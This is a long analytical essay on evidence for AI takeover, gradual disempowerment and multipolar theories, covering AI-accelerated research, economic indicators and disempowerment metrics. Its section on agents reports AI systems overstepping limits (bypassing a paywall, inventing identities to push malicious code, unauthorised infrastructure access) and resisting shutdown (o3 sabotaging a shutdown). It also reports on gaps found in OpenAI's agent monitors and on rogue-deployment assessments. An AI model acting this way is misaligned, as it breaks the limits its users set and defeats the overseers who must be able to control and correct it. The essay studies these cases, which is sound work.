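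METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but it thinks other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic attributed the gains in the first Mythos model to human research. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates 1.7 times. That effect is so much larger than the *AI 2027* team had expected that they now forecast much earlier dates.

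The 80% matters more than the doubling, because progress can accelerate this much without any feedback loop. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, and people did nearly all of that research. Someone who sees AI as a normal technology therefore has no reason to find an acceleration of this size alarming. However, METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so the recent doubling comes on top of the earlier acceleration.

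Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR writes that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the hidden material includes intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The details of bottlenecks would be the most useful for judging whether the acceleration will continue. METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the disagreement.

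The public therefore has to take METR's conclusion partly on trust. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague reviewed this person's work. It also said that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Neither fact suggests that METR exaggerated the acceleration. Mowshowitz complains that METR's staff had not expected much acceleration, which makes the finding more credible because they were not trying to confirm something they already believed.

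The result also surprised many people who worry about takeover. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A result that surprises both camps can still favour one of them. Suppose a result like METR's had a 10% chance of appearing by now under the self-acceleration theory and a 2% chance under the normal-technology view. The result would then favour self-acceleration by 5 to 1. These probabilities are invented, as are those below that have no named source.

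### From faster models to faster researchers

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, argues that doubling the overall rate of progress requires researchers to speed up by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from training compute and from better algorithms. If algorithms normally account for a share s of progress, and compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms must improve 1 + 1/s times as fast to double the total rate, which is 3 times for s = 1/2 and 2.5 times for s = 2/3. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

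Better algorithms in turn require labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model in which the two matter equally,

rate of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

so tripling the rate without more compute takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range of 2 to 3 becomes 4 to 9. She raises this to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

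This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and Cotra's answer depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. Making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast takes about 6 times as much labour if labour has an exponent of 0.5, 3.7 times as much if the exponent is 0.7, and 21 times as much if it is 0.3.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defined a fourfold gain as equivalent to every employee, without AI, working four hours on every activity for each hour that passes. It considered it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached this level, and stated in advance that evidence convincing its author otherwise would radically shorten the author's timelines. Cotra estimates that Anthropic has now reached this level.

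### What the next year should show

The two views differ most clearly on whether the acceleration continues. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. The outcome depends mainly on how much AI software efficiency improves each time cumulative research effort doubles. If efficiency more than doubles, fully automated research keeps accelerating even with a fixed stock of chips, but if it less than doubles, research slows down.

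In a July post on the economics of self-improvement, METR (2026) calls the effect of better models on algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of this loop. Shortages of data, computing power or experiments could stall an acceleration, but METR does not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR, in its work at Anthropic, also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

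If Anthropic's pace of progress rose to three or four times the old rate by late 2027, mostly because of AI, it would be hard to argue that ordinary bottlenecks apply. A return to the old rate would be strong evidence against the theory that AI speeds up its own development, unless companies had deliberately slowed down. Critics say takeover theorists make no predictions that could fail before a takeover, and this indicator provides one.

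If AI progress held steady at twice its old rate, the result would be harder to interpret. Someone who thinks experiments limit the speed of research would call this the maximum pace, while someone who expects AI to speed up its own development could call it a pause before full automation. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that new data may not resolve experts' disagreements about the future, because they also make different assumptions about how AI research works.

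Measurement errors could also favour one side by making a real acceleration look like a slowdown, because a model that already answers nearly every question correctly can't raise its score much. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure, and METR found Anthropic's benchmarks increasingly saturated. Anyone planning to compare the pace in 2027 with today's should agree now on harder tests.

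### A threshold that expectation can meet

According to Cotra, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if the acceleration is plausibly due to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

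In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

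In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

This is a sensible safety rule, because a company that waited for a year of data would introduce its safeguards a year late. But the announcement is weak evidence about whether AI speeds up its own development, because the company's expectation comes partly from that theory. Suppose Anthropic had a 90% chance of announcing this if AI-driven progress was about to double, and a 60% chance if it wasn't, because its staff have expected it for years. The announcement would then favour self-acceleration by only 1.5 to 1. The statement is more credible than a blog post because misleading investors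 has legal consequences, but investors may like to hear that a company's technology is about to improve rapidly.

Later results also can't falsify a threshold that is met by expectation. If progress slows in 2027, Anthropic can still truthfully say that in 2026 it expected faster progress. Anthropic could fix this by publishing the expectation as a forecast, such as an 80% chance that AECI scores will grow at least twice as fast over the next twelve months as in a named earlier period, along with its estimate of how much of the increase AI will cause.

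Even if the test required observation, it would be hard to apply. An estimate of 1.9 with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't show whether the true figure is above 2. METR also used a different baseline from the policy's. It compared recent progress with March 2024 to October 2025, which it warns may have been an unusually slow period for Anthropic, whereas the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate. Cotra nevertheless reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. That is a reasonable reading of the central estimate, but the public data can't establish it.

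### Would the economy show it?

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus proposed tests that use national statistics and so don't depend on any company's cooperation. He looked for signs that computing was about to make economic growth accelerate without limit. For that to happen, computers would have to substitute easily for other inputs, above all human labour. Productivity growth should then speed up, capital's share of income should rise, and information technology should make up a growing part of the capital stock. Most of the tests were negative for the United States. Capital's share and information technology's part of the capital stock were rising, but slowly enough that he put any singularity many decades away.

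Newer figures are also mixed. US labour productivity in the third quarter of 2025 was about 1.9% higher than a year before, close to its long-run average. Labour's share of income in the US business sector had fallen to about 54%, the lowest since records began in 1947. This fall meets Nordhaus's test for capital's share, but much of it happened in the 2000s, well before generative AI.

Revenue at AI companies has moved much faster. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate earlier in 2026. Anthropic's growth has since slowed to about 47% over the previous quarter, or nearly fivefold at an annual rate, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, a November 2026 article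 in Fortune. These companies are still a small part of the economy, and rapid growth in one industry is compatible with slow diffusion across the economy, at least for a few years.

Nordhaus's tests can do little to distinguish takeover from normal technology. If AI companies automate their own research first, the decisive changes could happen inside a few data centres while national productivity still looks ordinary. The tests are better at distinguishing normal technology from an economic boom that comes well before any takeover.

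Long-term interest rates might give earlier warning, because they depend on what people expect. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish set out the argument in a 2023 essay and then in the paper *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People who expect AI to make them much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect it to kill them. In either case borrowers must offer more to attract savings, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise. A simplified version of the standard model is

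r = ρ + γ × g + h

where r is the real rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected yearly growth in consumption and h is the yearly probability of extinction. The factor γ describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If people expect 10% growth, it rises to 11%. If they expect ordinary growth and a 2% yearly chance of extinction, it rises to 5%.

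In January 2023, when thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded roughly 1.5%, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded in their essay that markets did not expect transformative AI within thirty years. By the end of 2025 the yield had risen to around 2.5%. They would predict this rise if investors were starting to take transformative AI seriously, but government deficits and heavy borrowing to build data centres could raise rates even if AI is a normal technology.

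Over shorter periods, however, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, 2025) found that long-term yields tended to fall around major model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. If expecting explosive growth or extinction raises yields, these falls suggest that investors came to see those outcomes as less likely.

Low interest rates are evidence against short AI timelines only to the extent that investors know something about AI. The people who have seen Anthropic's redacted data could not move the market for US government debt, even if they bet everything they owned. Someone who expects extinction also gains little from a bet that pays off when it happens, so to profit in time they need other investors to become worried first.

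### Agents that exceed their instructions

The claim about unintended goals is harder to test with numbers. On the normal-technology view, a misbehaving agent is faulty software, so failures should become more common when companies give agents wide access and vague instructions, and less common as they tighten permissions and testing. The takeover theory predicts worse failures, in which a system breaks rules it has understood, hides what it did, and does similar things again after its developers thought they had trained it to stop.

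Agents do exceed their instructions. Bot Mutiny describes how Claude, while working on a statistics project inside Anthropic, got around a paywall to collect vote counts from Georgia, which nobody had asked it to do. Anthropic says Claude did not access any voter registration system or individual voter records. In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real volunteer on the code-sharing site GitHub into approving malicious code. The institute says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm.

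dprkay links to OpenAI's report on a similar problem, in which an agent gained unauthorised access to the company's research infrastructure in July 2026 during tests of hacking ability. METR has also investigated how agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

It is difficult to tell whether such cases show intent or error. In the Georgia case, Claude may have assumed that it was allowed to access the data because it technically could, or it may have recognised the fee as a barrier and ignored it to finish the job. It would have made the same request for an access token either way. In a hacking test, the agent's task is to break into something, so an agent that attacks the wrong system may have misjudged the limits of the exercise.

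Researchers can sometimes tell these explanations apart by changing the instructions and running the task again. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down partway through. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, but in 7 when Palisade added an instruction to allow it. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then found that Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped interfering once they told it that the shutdown took priority over the task. They thought confusion about priorities explained the behaviour better than a drive for self-preservation. But Palisade later found that some models still resisted when the instructions were explicit.

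A repeat of this kind provides far stronger evidence than the original incident. Suppose an incident like the Georgia one has a 90% chance of occurring if models have acquired unintended goals, and a 70% chance if they merely make mistakes. The incident then favours unintended goals by 1.3 to 1. If the agent still breaks the rule after being told it explicitly, and conceals this, the probabilities might be 30% and 3%, a ratio of 10 to 1. Companies that report incidents should therefore also report what happened when they tried again with clear instructions.

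An agent can be dangerous without having a secret plan. If it understands a prohibition and ignores it to complete a task, it is already pursuing a goal its makers did not intend, which is to finish the task by any means. This behavior supports the claim about unintended goals. It gives much less support to the stronger claim that AI systems seek power for their own ends, because the agent may not try to keep the access it gained once the task is over.

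Raw incident counts are also misleading. If companies report twice as many incidents in a year when agents work three times as many hours, the number of incidents per hour has fallen by a third. Every behavioural indicator is weaker when models suspect they are being tested, because their good behaviour may show only that they recognised the test.

### Gaining the means to act

An AI system with unintended goals can't take over unless it obtains computing power, money or access to important systems, and keeps them after people notice. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish between what an AI system can do and how much power people let it have. They expect familiar precautions, such as limited permissions and monitoring, to keep even very capable systems under control. Takeover theorists expect capable systems to find ways around these precautions.

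AI companies are a natural place to look for indicators, because their agents work near the computers that train and run the most advanced models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of "rogue deployment" at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which METR examined how likely it was that the companies' internal agents could start operating outside their developers' control. In a later three-week exercise, METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored OpenAI's internal agents. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected production, but METR has not verified this.

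Repeating the exercise after each new generation of models would be more informative than finding a single vulnerability, which does little to separate the theories because nearly all software has some. If testers need more time to get past the monitors with each generation, ordinary security is keeping up. If they need less, or if an agent exploits a vulnerability before any tester finds it, the takeover theory gains support.

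Evidence about how much access AI agents have overlaps with evidence about how much AI is accelerating research. To speed up research, a company has to let its agents write code, start experiments and use large amounts of computing power. If its staff merge eight times as much code as before, they probably can't review each line as carefully. Relying more on AI therefore speeds up research and gives agents more opportunities.

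A loss of control might be irreversible by the time an outsider could observe it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes between the date when AI takes over AI research, the point of no return, and the date of a visible takeover. Companies could report the first date from their own records. The point of no return might pass unnoticed, so there would be no source to settle a question about it.

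Mowshowitz also reports that Christiano, who earlier bet on the Olympiad, now thinks a takeover is possible within six to twelve months. As with warning shots, one quiet year would be weak evidence against this view. The pace of research and the results of repeated security tests could provide much stronger evidence in that year.

| Indicator | If a takeover is coming | If AI is a normal technology | Latest public value |
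|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI progress at a leading company | Keeps rising as AI does more of the research | May rise, then levels off | About 2 times the earlier rate at Anthropic in October 2026; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| Share of the acceleration due to AI | Rises towards 100% | People and other inputs remain important | Perhaps 80%, by METR's guess |
| Researchers' speed with AI | Keeps multiplying | Large gains on some tasks, smaller gains overall | 12 times in informal polls; about 10 times by Cotra's estimate |
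| US productivity growth | Might stay ordinary until late | Rises gradually over decades | About 1.9% in the year to the third quarter of 2025 |
| Long-term real interest rates | Rise sharply, if investors see it coming | Stay within their usual range | Around 2.5% on thirty-year US bonds at the end of 2025 |
| Agents exceeding instructions | Violations persist despite clear rules, and agents hide them | Violations per hour of use fall as instructions and permissions improve | Several serious cases in 2026; no reliable rate |
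| Gaps in the monitoring of internal agents | Agents find and use gaps faster than companies close them | Companies close gaps as they do in other software | Testers found gaps at OpenAI in July 2026; the company says it has patched those affecting production |

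## Indicators for gradual disempowerment

People could lose influence over the world even if AI systems never disobeyed anyone. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people influence the economy, culture and the state on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy. People also influence them without trying, because firms need workers and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI did this work better and more cheaply, both kinds of influence would weaken.

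### How the loss would spread

In the economy, competition would push firms to replace people with AI, even firms whose managers would rather keep them. Workers would lose their bargaining power, and households that live on wages would lose much of their influence over what firms produce. In culture, people have always written the songs, taught the children and spread the rumours, so ideas that ruined their followers tended to die out. AI systems could create and spread ideas whether or not those ideas were good for people.

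David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries "because they've needed us". He said states that educated people and gave them political power ended up with better armies and more productive economies. Governments have also needed people to carry out their orders, and machines that follow orders would remove that check on their power. In August 1991, for example, a coup in Moscow collapsed partly because elite troops would not storm the parliament building.

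Each loss would make the others more likely. Companies that profit from automation can lobby against limits on it, people surrounded by AI-made culture may come to see those limits as pointless, and a government that depends on tax revenue from AI has a reason to allow more of it.

Oil-rich countries offer a partial test of gradual disempowerment, because a government that gets most of its money from oil depends less on its citizens' work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes this comparison with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, but its claim that most of their citizens live in abject poverty is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens. These two countries still fit the theory better than poor ones would, because their citizens are fairly comfortable but have little say in who governs them. Norway is the obvious counterexample,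 since it has had oil money for half a century and is a healthy democracy. However, it was a democracy before it found oil, and its government still needs Norwegians to work and pay tax, so it can't show what happens when a state stops needing people.

### What should change, and when

Labour's share of income is the most familiar indicator, but it would probably start to fall only midway through gradual disempowerment, because firms can let AI make decisions long before they lay off the people who used to make them. Because the share has already declined, a faster fall would be stronger evidence of disempowerment than a new low.

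The share of government revenue that comes from taxing work relates more closely to the political part of the theory. Suppose a country taxes income from work at 30% and income from capital at 20%. (These rates are invented, as are any unsourced figures in the examples below.) If labour's share of income falls from 60% to 40%, the share of revenue from work falls from 69% to 50%. If the government then raises the tax on capital to 30% to pay for a basic income, work provides only 40% of revenue.

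So a generous response to job losses makes this indicator look worse, and the situation it tracks may really be worse. The token-tax paper recommends taxing AI before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens, but by its own argument a state funded by such a tax needs its citizens less. A question-writer would also have to separate taxes on wages from other income taxes. In the United States, income and payroll taxes have recently brought in more than four-fifths of federal revenue, but income tax also falls on dividends and capital gains.

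Changes inside organisations should show up sooner. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and how much money these systems spend unsupervised. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), by the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, adds how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether a system handles one task or many. Boudreaux cares most about the trend, because millions of sensible decisions to delegate could leave nobody really deciding anything.

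Cultural indicators should also change early. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much widely consumed content is created mostly by AI. A narrower measure would count text that AI systems write for other AI systems, such as job applications that one model drafts and another rejects, because people neither write nor read it. But most such text is trivial, so its volume is weak evidence of who shapes people's values.

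*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a community in which good decisions require both general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of one's own circumstances. People who learn for themselves also add to the shared stock. An AI agent that gives excellent personal advice weakens their reason to learn, so the stock shrinks. According to the MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, modestly accurate AI can do more good than harm in this model, but very accurate AI does more harm than good, and there can be a tipping point in the stock of knowledge. The result is theoretical, and nobody has shown that a real community is near such a point. One early sign might be a fall in the questions that people ask and answer in public, as happened on the programmers' site Stack Overflow after ChatGPT appeared. But some of those programmers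 may be learning just as much in private.

Living standards are a poor early indicator because they could rise while people lose their say. Duvenaud expects the short run to look very good for the average person, with cheaper and better services. He expects the frightening phase later, once the machine economy has doubled so many times that people have to compete with it for land or energy. Fast economic growth, which Nordhaus's tests are designed to detect, would also be compatible with people losing their say.

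| Indicator | Domain | When it would move | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions without human review | All | Early | The decisions may be trivial |
| Time that reviewers have for each decision | All | Early | Better tools may make review faster |
| Text that AI writes for AI | Culture | Early | Most of it may not matter to anyone |
| Knowledge that people share in public | Culture | Early | People may be learning in private |
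| Labour's share of income | Economy | Midway | Human owners may gain what workers lose |
| Share of tax revenue that comes from work | State | Midway | Taxing AI to support people also lowers it |
| Match between policy and public opinion | State | Late | It may have been weak before AI |
| Policing and military work that needs no people | State | Late, and hard to reverse | Governments keep much of it secret |
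| Households' access to food, land and energy | Economy | Too late | Shortages have many other causes |

The indicators in the later rows may never have time to change. Duvenaud told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the most likely future is some gradual disempowerment followed by a failure of alignment or a much faster takeover. The early indicators therefore can do little to distinguish his theory from the takeover theory, and are more useful for distinguishing it from the view of AI as normal technology.

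### The trouble with counting AI use

People use AI more both when it gives them power and when they are losing power. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on a forum for AI safety researchers, argues that many proposed measures ignore this. For instance, programmers who use AI to write all their code may just be getting more done. The website *Tracking AI Influence* collects measures of AI's influence over the economy, culture and other parts of society, but that influence could grow in either case. Nearly everyone expects heavy use of AI, so observing it has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

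Boudreaux has noticed both effects in himself. He can now build apps and simulations he never thought he could, and in that sense his agency has grown. But he writes down his own ideas before asking a model anything, because he worries that he will accept whatever it gives him.

The rate at which people override AI is ambiguous for the same reason. Suppose reviewers at a benefits office reject 2% of an AI system's recommendations. The system may be wrong 2% of the time and the reviewers catch every mistake, or it may be wrong 10% of the time and they catch one mistake in five. To find out, the office could slip in recommendations it knows to be wrong and count how many the reviewers reject. The post on measuring disempowerment proposes this as a test for rubber-stamping. One commenter replied that the test would mostly catch failures that are easy to imagine, and would miss reviewers who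 spot a mistake but keep quiet because they fear legal liability.

The post also suggests interviewing AI users about whether they feel disempowered and testing whether they can predict what a system will do. An artist who can make the picture they have in mind has more power than one who types prompts and picks the best result, even if both produce equally good pictures.

For groups rather than individuals, Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, track decisive coalitions, the sets of members who can settle a question if they agree. They examine how these coalitions are distributed, how small they can be and who belongs to them. For example, five people who decide by majority can form ten coalitions of three. If AI systems replace two of the people, only one of the ten coalitions consists entirely of people. If the two systems are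 copies of one model and always vote together, they need only one person's vote to win, so the people can outvote them only if all three agree.

People can also lose influence even when a committee's membership stays the same. If an AI system picks three job candidates out of fifty, the committee's five members still choose freely among the three, but they never hear about the other forty-seven. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control. An auditor who only counted votes would miss this, so the auditor also has to check what the system leaves out, perhaps by showing the committee a random sample of rejected candidates.

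In the end state of Moon and Boudreaux's model, a single smallest coalition decides everything. That outcome also describes a human dictatorship, so an observer would need to know who is in the coalition before counting the outcome as evidence for gradual disempowerment.

### Could people take the task back?

A more direct approach is to ask what would happen if people wanted to stop relying on AI. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it, so dependence on AI alone is not enough.

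Results alone can hide a loss of this kind. Say a manager's decisions would score 60 out of 100 without AI and 80 with it. After ten years they still score 80 with AI, but would now score only 40 without it. Her results haven't changed, but she can no longer afford to reject the AI's advice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) gives a formal version of such comparisons:

disempowerment = what the person could have achieved alone − what they can expect to achieve with the AI's advice

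Both terms use the person's original goals. In this model, a person can achieve less through their own choices as the AI's influence over them grows, even if their goals stay the same. The model leaves out a harder case, in which the AI's advice changes those goals.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires preserving the necessary expertise and institutions. A hospital or tax office could switch off AI in one department for a week each year, then record how much the work slowed, how many more errors people made and how long they took to recover. If these effects grow every year, people are losing the choice to work without AI, whereas stable effects mean they still have it.

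People don't need to be able to take back every task. Few of us are worse off for being unable to navigate by the stars, for example. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) uses the term "governable dependence" for reliance that people can observe and that preserves the abilities their roles still require. The drills should therefore focus on work where people are supposed to supervise AI, challenge it or step in when it fails.

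A company could pass a drill because its staff can do the work, yet be unable to pay them without losing customers to a cheaper, automated rival. A fair test of reversibility should therefore include some real cases in which an organisation took a task back and kept it for several years.

### The planned index

Duvenaud said in the same interview that Deger Turan, the head of Metaculus and another co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, was working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. They do not appear to have published it by December 2026. Duvenaud explained that such an index is difficult to build because, to say that a group can no longer advocate for its own interests, we have to define what the group wants and work out what would have happened if it had wanted something else.

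An index would also need weights, and a simple average could be misleading. If labour's share of income fell by a fifth while election turnout rose by a fifth, the average might not change, even though more people might be voting because they were losing their jobs. It would be safer to publish the economic, cultural and political measures separately and say in advance which combinations would be alarming.

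### What 1.5 million conversations show

The best large-scale data so far are about individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of its four authors, Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They consider a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. For instance, someone may be deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into ranking economic growth above nature when she doesn't believe that, or draft a public comment for her that misstates her opinion.

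A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are or what they did afterwards, so the researchers mainly rated the potential for each kind of harm as none, mild, moderate or severe. An AI that fails to correct a wrong statistic has mild potential to distort beliefs, while one that confirms a delusion about a government plot has severe potential. For actions, the scale runs from users who ask for input on minor choices to users who hand over many decisions in different parts of their lives. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user who regretted sending a message that Claude had written.

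| What the AI could distort | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but at a hundred million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development. The researchers think they have probably underestimated actual harm, since most people who regret following advice don't return to tell the chatbot.

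The numbers are only approximate. Claude Opus 4.5 did the grading, and more than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". The study also covers only one company's chatbot and looks at each conversation separately, so it can't detect someone who gets good advice every day and slowly stops thinking for themselves.

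To look for a trend, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the increase. The increase roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but users may also have become more willing to discuss their problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Complaints about ordinary mistakes may also have dwindled as models made fewer of them, leaving troubling conversations as a larger share of the sample. The trend is a good reason to keep measuring, but it isn't yet evidence that people in general are losing their judgement.

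Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favourably than average. This was true even when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but not when they had acted on the AI's advice and regretted it. This suggests that asking people whether they feel disempowered is an unreliable way to measure disempowerment.

Harm to individual judgement is also different from a loss of collective influence. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and point out that it always depends on who is in control and at what level. A person can follow bad relationship advice from a chatbot and still have a job, a vote and a union, while someone who reasons well can have no influence because nobody needs her work.

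Sharma and colleagues suggest one way the first problem could lead to the second. People who work with AI may outcompete people who work without it, and if their work reflects human values less faithfully, more of the economy and culture will too. Whether individual distortions add up depends on their direction. If chatbots changed the votes of 1% of an electorate at random, the changes would roughly cancel out, but if all those voters switched from one party to its main rival, the margin would move by two percentage points. Researchers could therefore learn more about collective influence by checking whether AI pushes many people the same way than by counting how many people it pushes.

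### Where is the resistance?

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenario, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In real societies, people notice what is happening and form movements, strike, go to court and vote for restrictions. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

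This is a serious gap in the theory, though it isn't especially reassuring. Jedlička expects that anticipating very advanced AI could alone set off major social conflict. His account is also hard to test, because he says the future may branch, reverse or change suddenly, and almost any history would fit that.

In reply to the point about resistance, Duvenaud expects politicians to promise to protect jobs and keep humans in charge, and then to fail because countries that restrict AI will fall behind those that don't. Researchers could test this by listing laws that require a human decision, for example in hiring, welfare or sentencing, and checking five years later whether the people making those decisions still reject bad AI recommendations. If most of these laws have become formalities, the result supports Duvenaud. If they still work and the countries that passed them have not fallen behind,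 it supports Jedlička.

Wiblin objected that people without jobs would have more time for politics than ever, and AI to help them, so it is odd to predict that they will lose political power. Duvenaud answered that governments would crack down on them because their activism would be so effective. That could happen, but his answer makes the theory hard to refute, since both quiet citizens and angry ones would count as evidence for it. He could fix this by saying how soon after a rise in protest he expects governments to restrict it, and in which countries.

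Wiblin also asked why people would lose out if they own the AI systems and collect the profits. Duvenaud pointed to the English aristocracy, which owned the land before the Industrial Revolution and mostly missed out on the new wealth, and to kings who became figureheads. He admitted he can't conclusively rule out that people could live off a small share forever. The aristocracy is also an awkward example because other people gained the power it lost.

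### What would count against the theory

Kulveit and colleagues don't say when disempowerment would happen, so years without it are only weak evidence against their theory. A fair test has to start once a condition is met, such as AI doing half of the work that people in some rich democracy were paid to do in 2025. The "administrative disempowerment" question, which covers sudden exclusion from money, voting or travel, would miss most of what the theory predicts after that point.

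The strongest evidence against the theory would be a government that kept serving people after it had stopped needing them. Political scientists can measure how often policy follows public opinion. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page did this in 2014 for 1,779 policy questions in the United States, and found that average citizens had almost no independent influence after controlling for the preferences of the wealthy and of interest groups. Other scholars dispute that result, but it shows why researchers need to establish a baseline now. Without one, they couldn't tell whether citizens had lost influence or had little to begin with. If policy matched public opinion as well ten years after a government stopped needing its people as it had before, that would count heavily against the claim that states serve people because they need them.

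Kulveit and colleagues expect dependence on AI to become harder to undo, so it would also count against the theory if organisations could give up AI as easily after ten years as after one. If annual drills showed that the cost of switching back was not rising, and some organisations did switch back and survived, people would still have a realistic way to recover their influence.

Finally, people might lose economic influence to AI without losing political or cultural influence. Like factory closures, job losses from AI will hit some regions years before others. If the theory is right, the regions hit first should later lose political influence too, and their residents should have less influence over the culture they consume. Researchers could compare these regions with similar ones where people kept their jobs. If the regions hit first became poorer but stayed just as able to win elections,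 change laws and make their own culture, AI would be causing unemployment without the wider loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

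## Indicators for a stable world of many AI powers

The theory of a stable multipolar world claims both that power will stay spread among several AI developers or states and that this arrangement will survive crises. The first claim does not prove the second, though people often treat it as if it did. Capable AI is widely available in both endings of one CFG scenario, but only one ends in a wave of automated hacking. In the calm ending, a huge training run disappoints and large companies have time to strengthen their defences.

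Analysts can count how widely power is spread today, but they can only infer whether the spread is stable.

### How far ahead is the leader?

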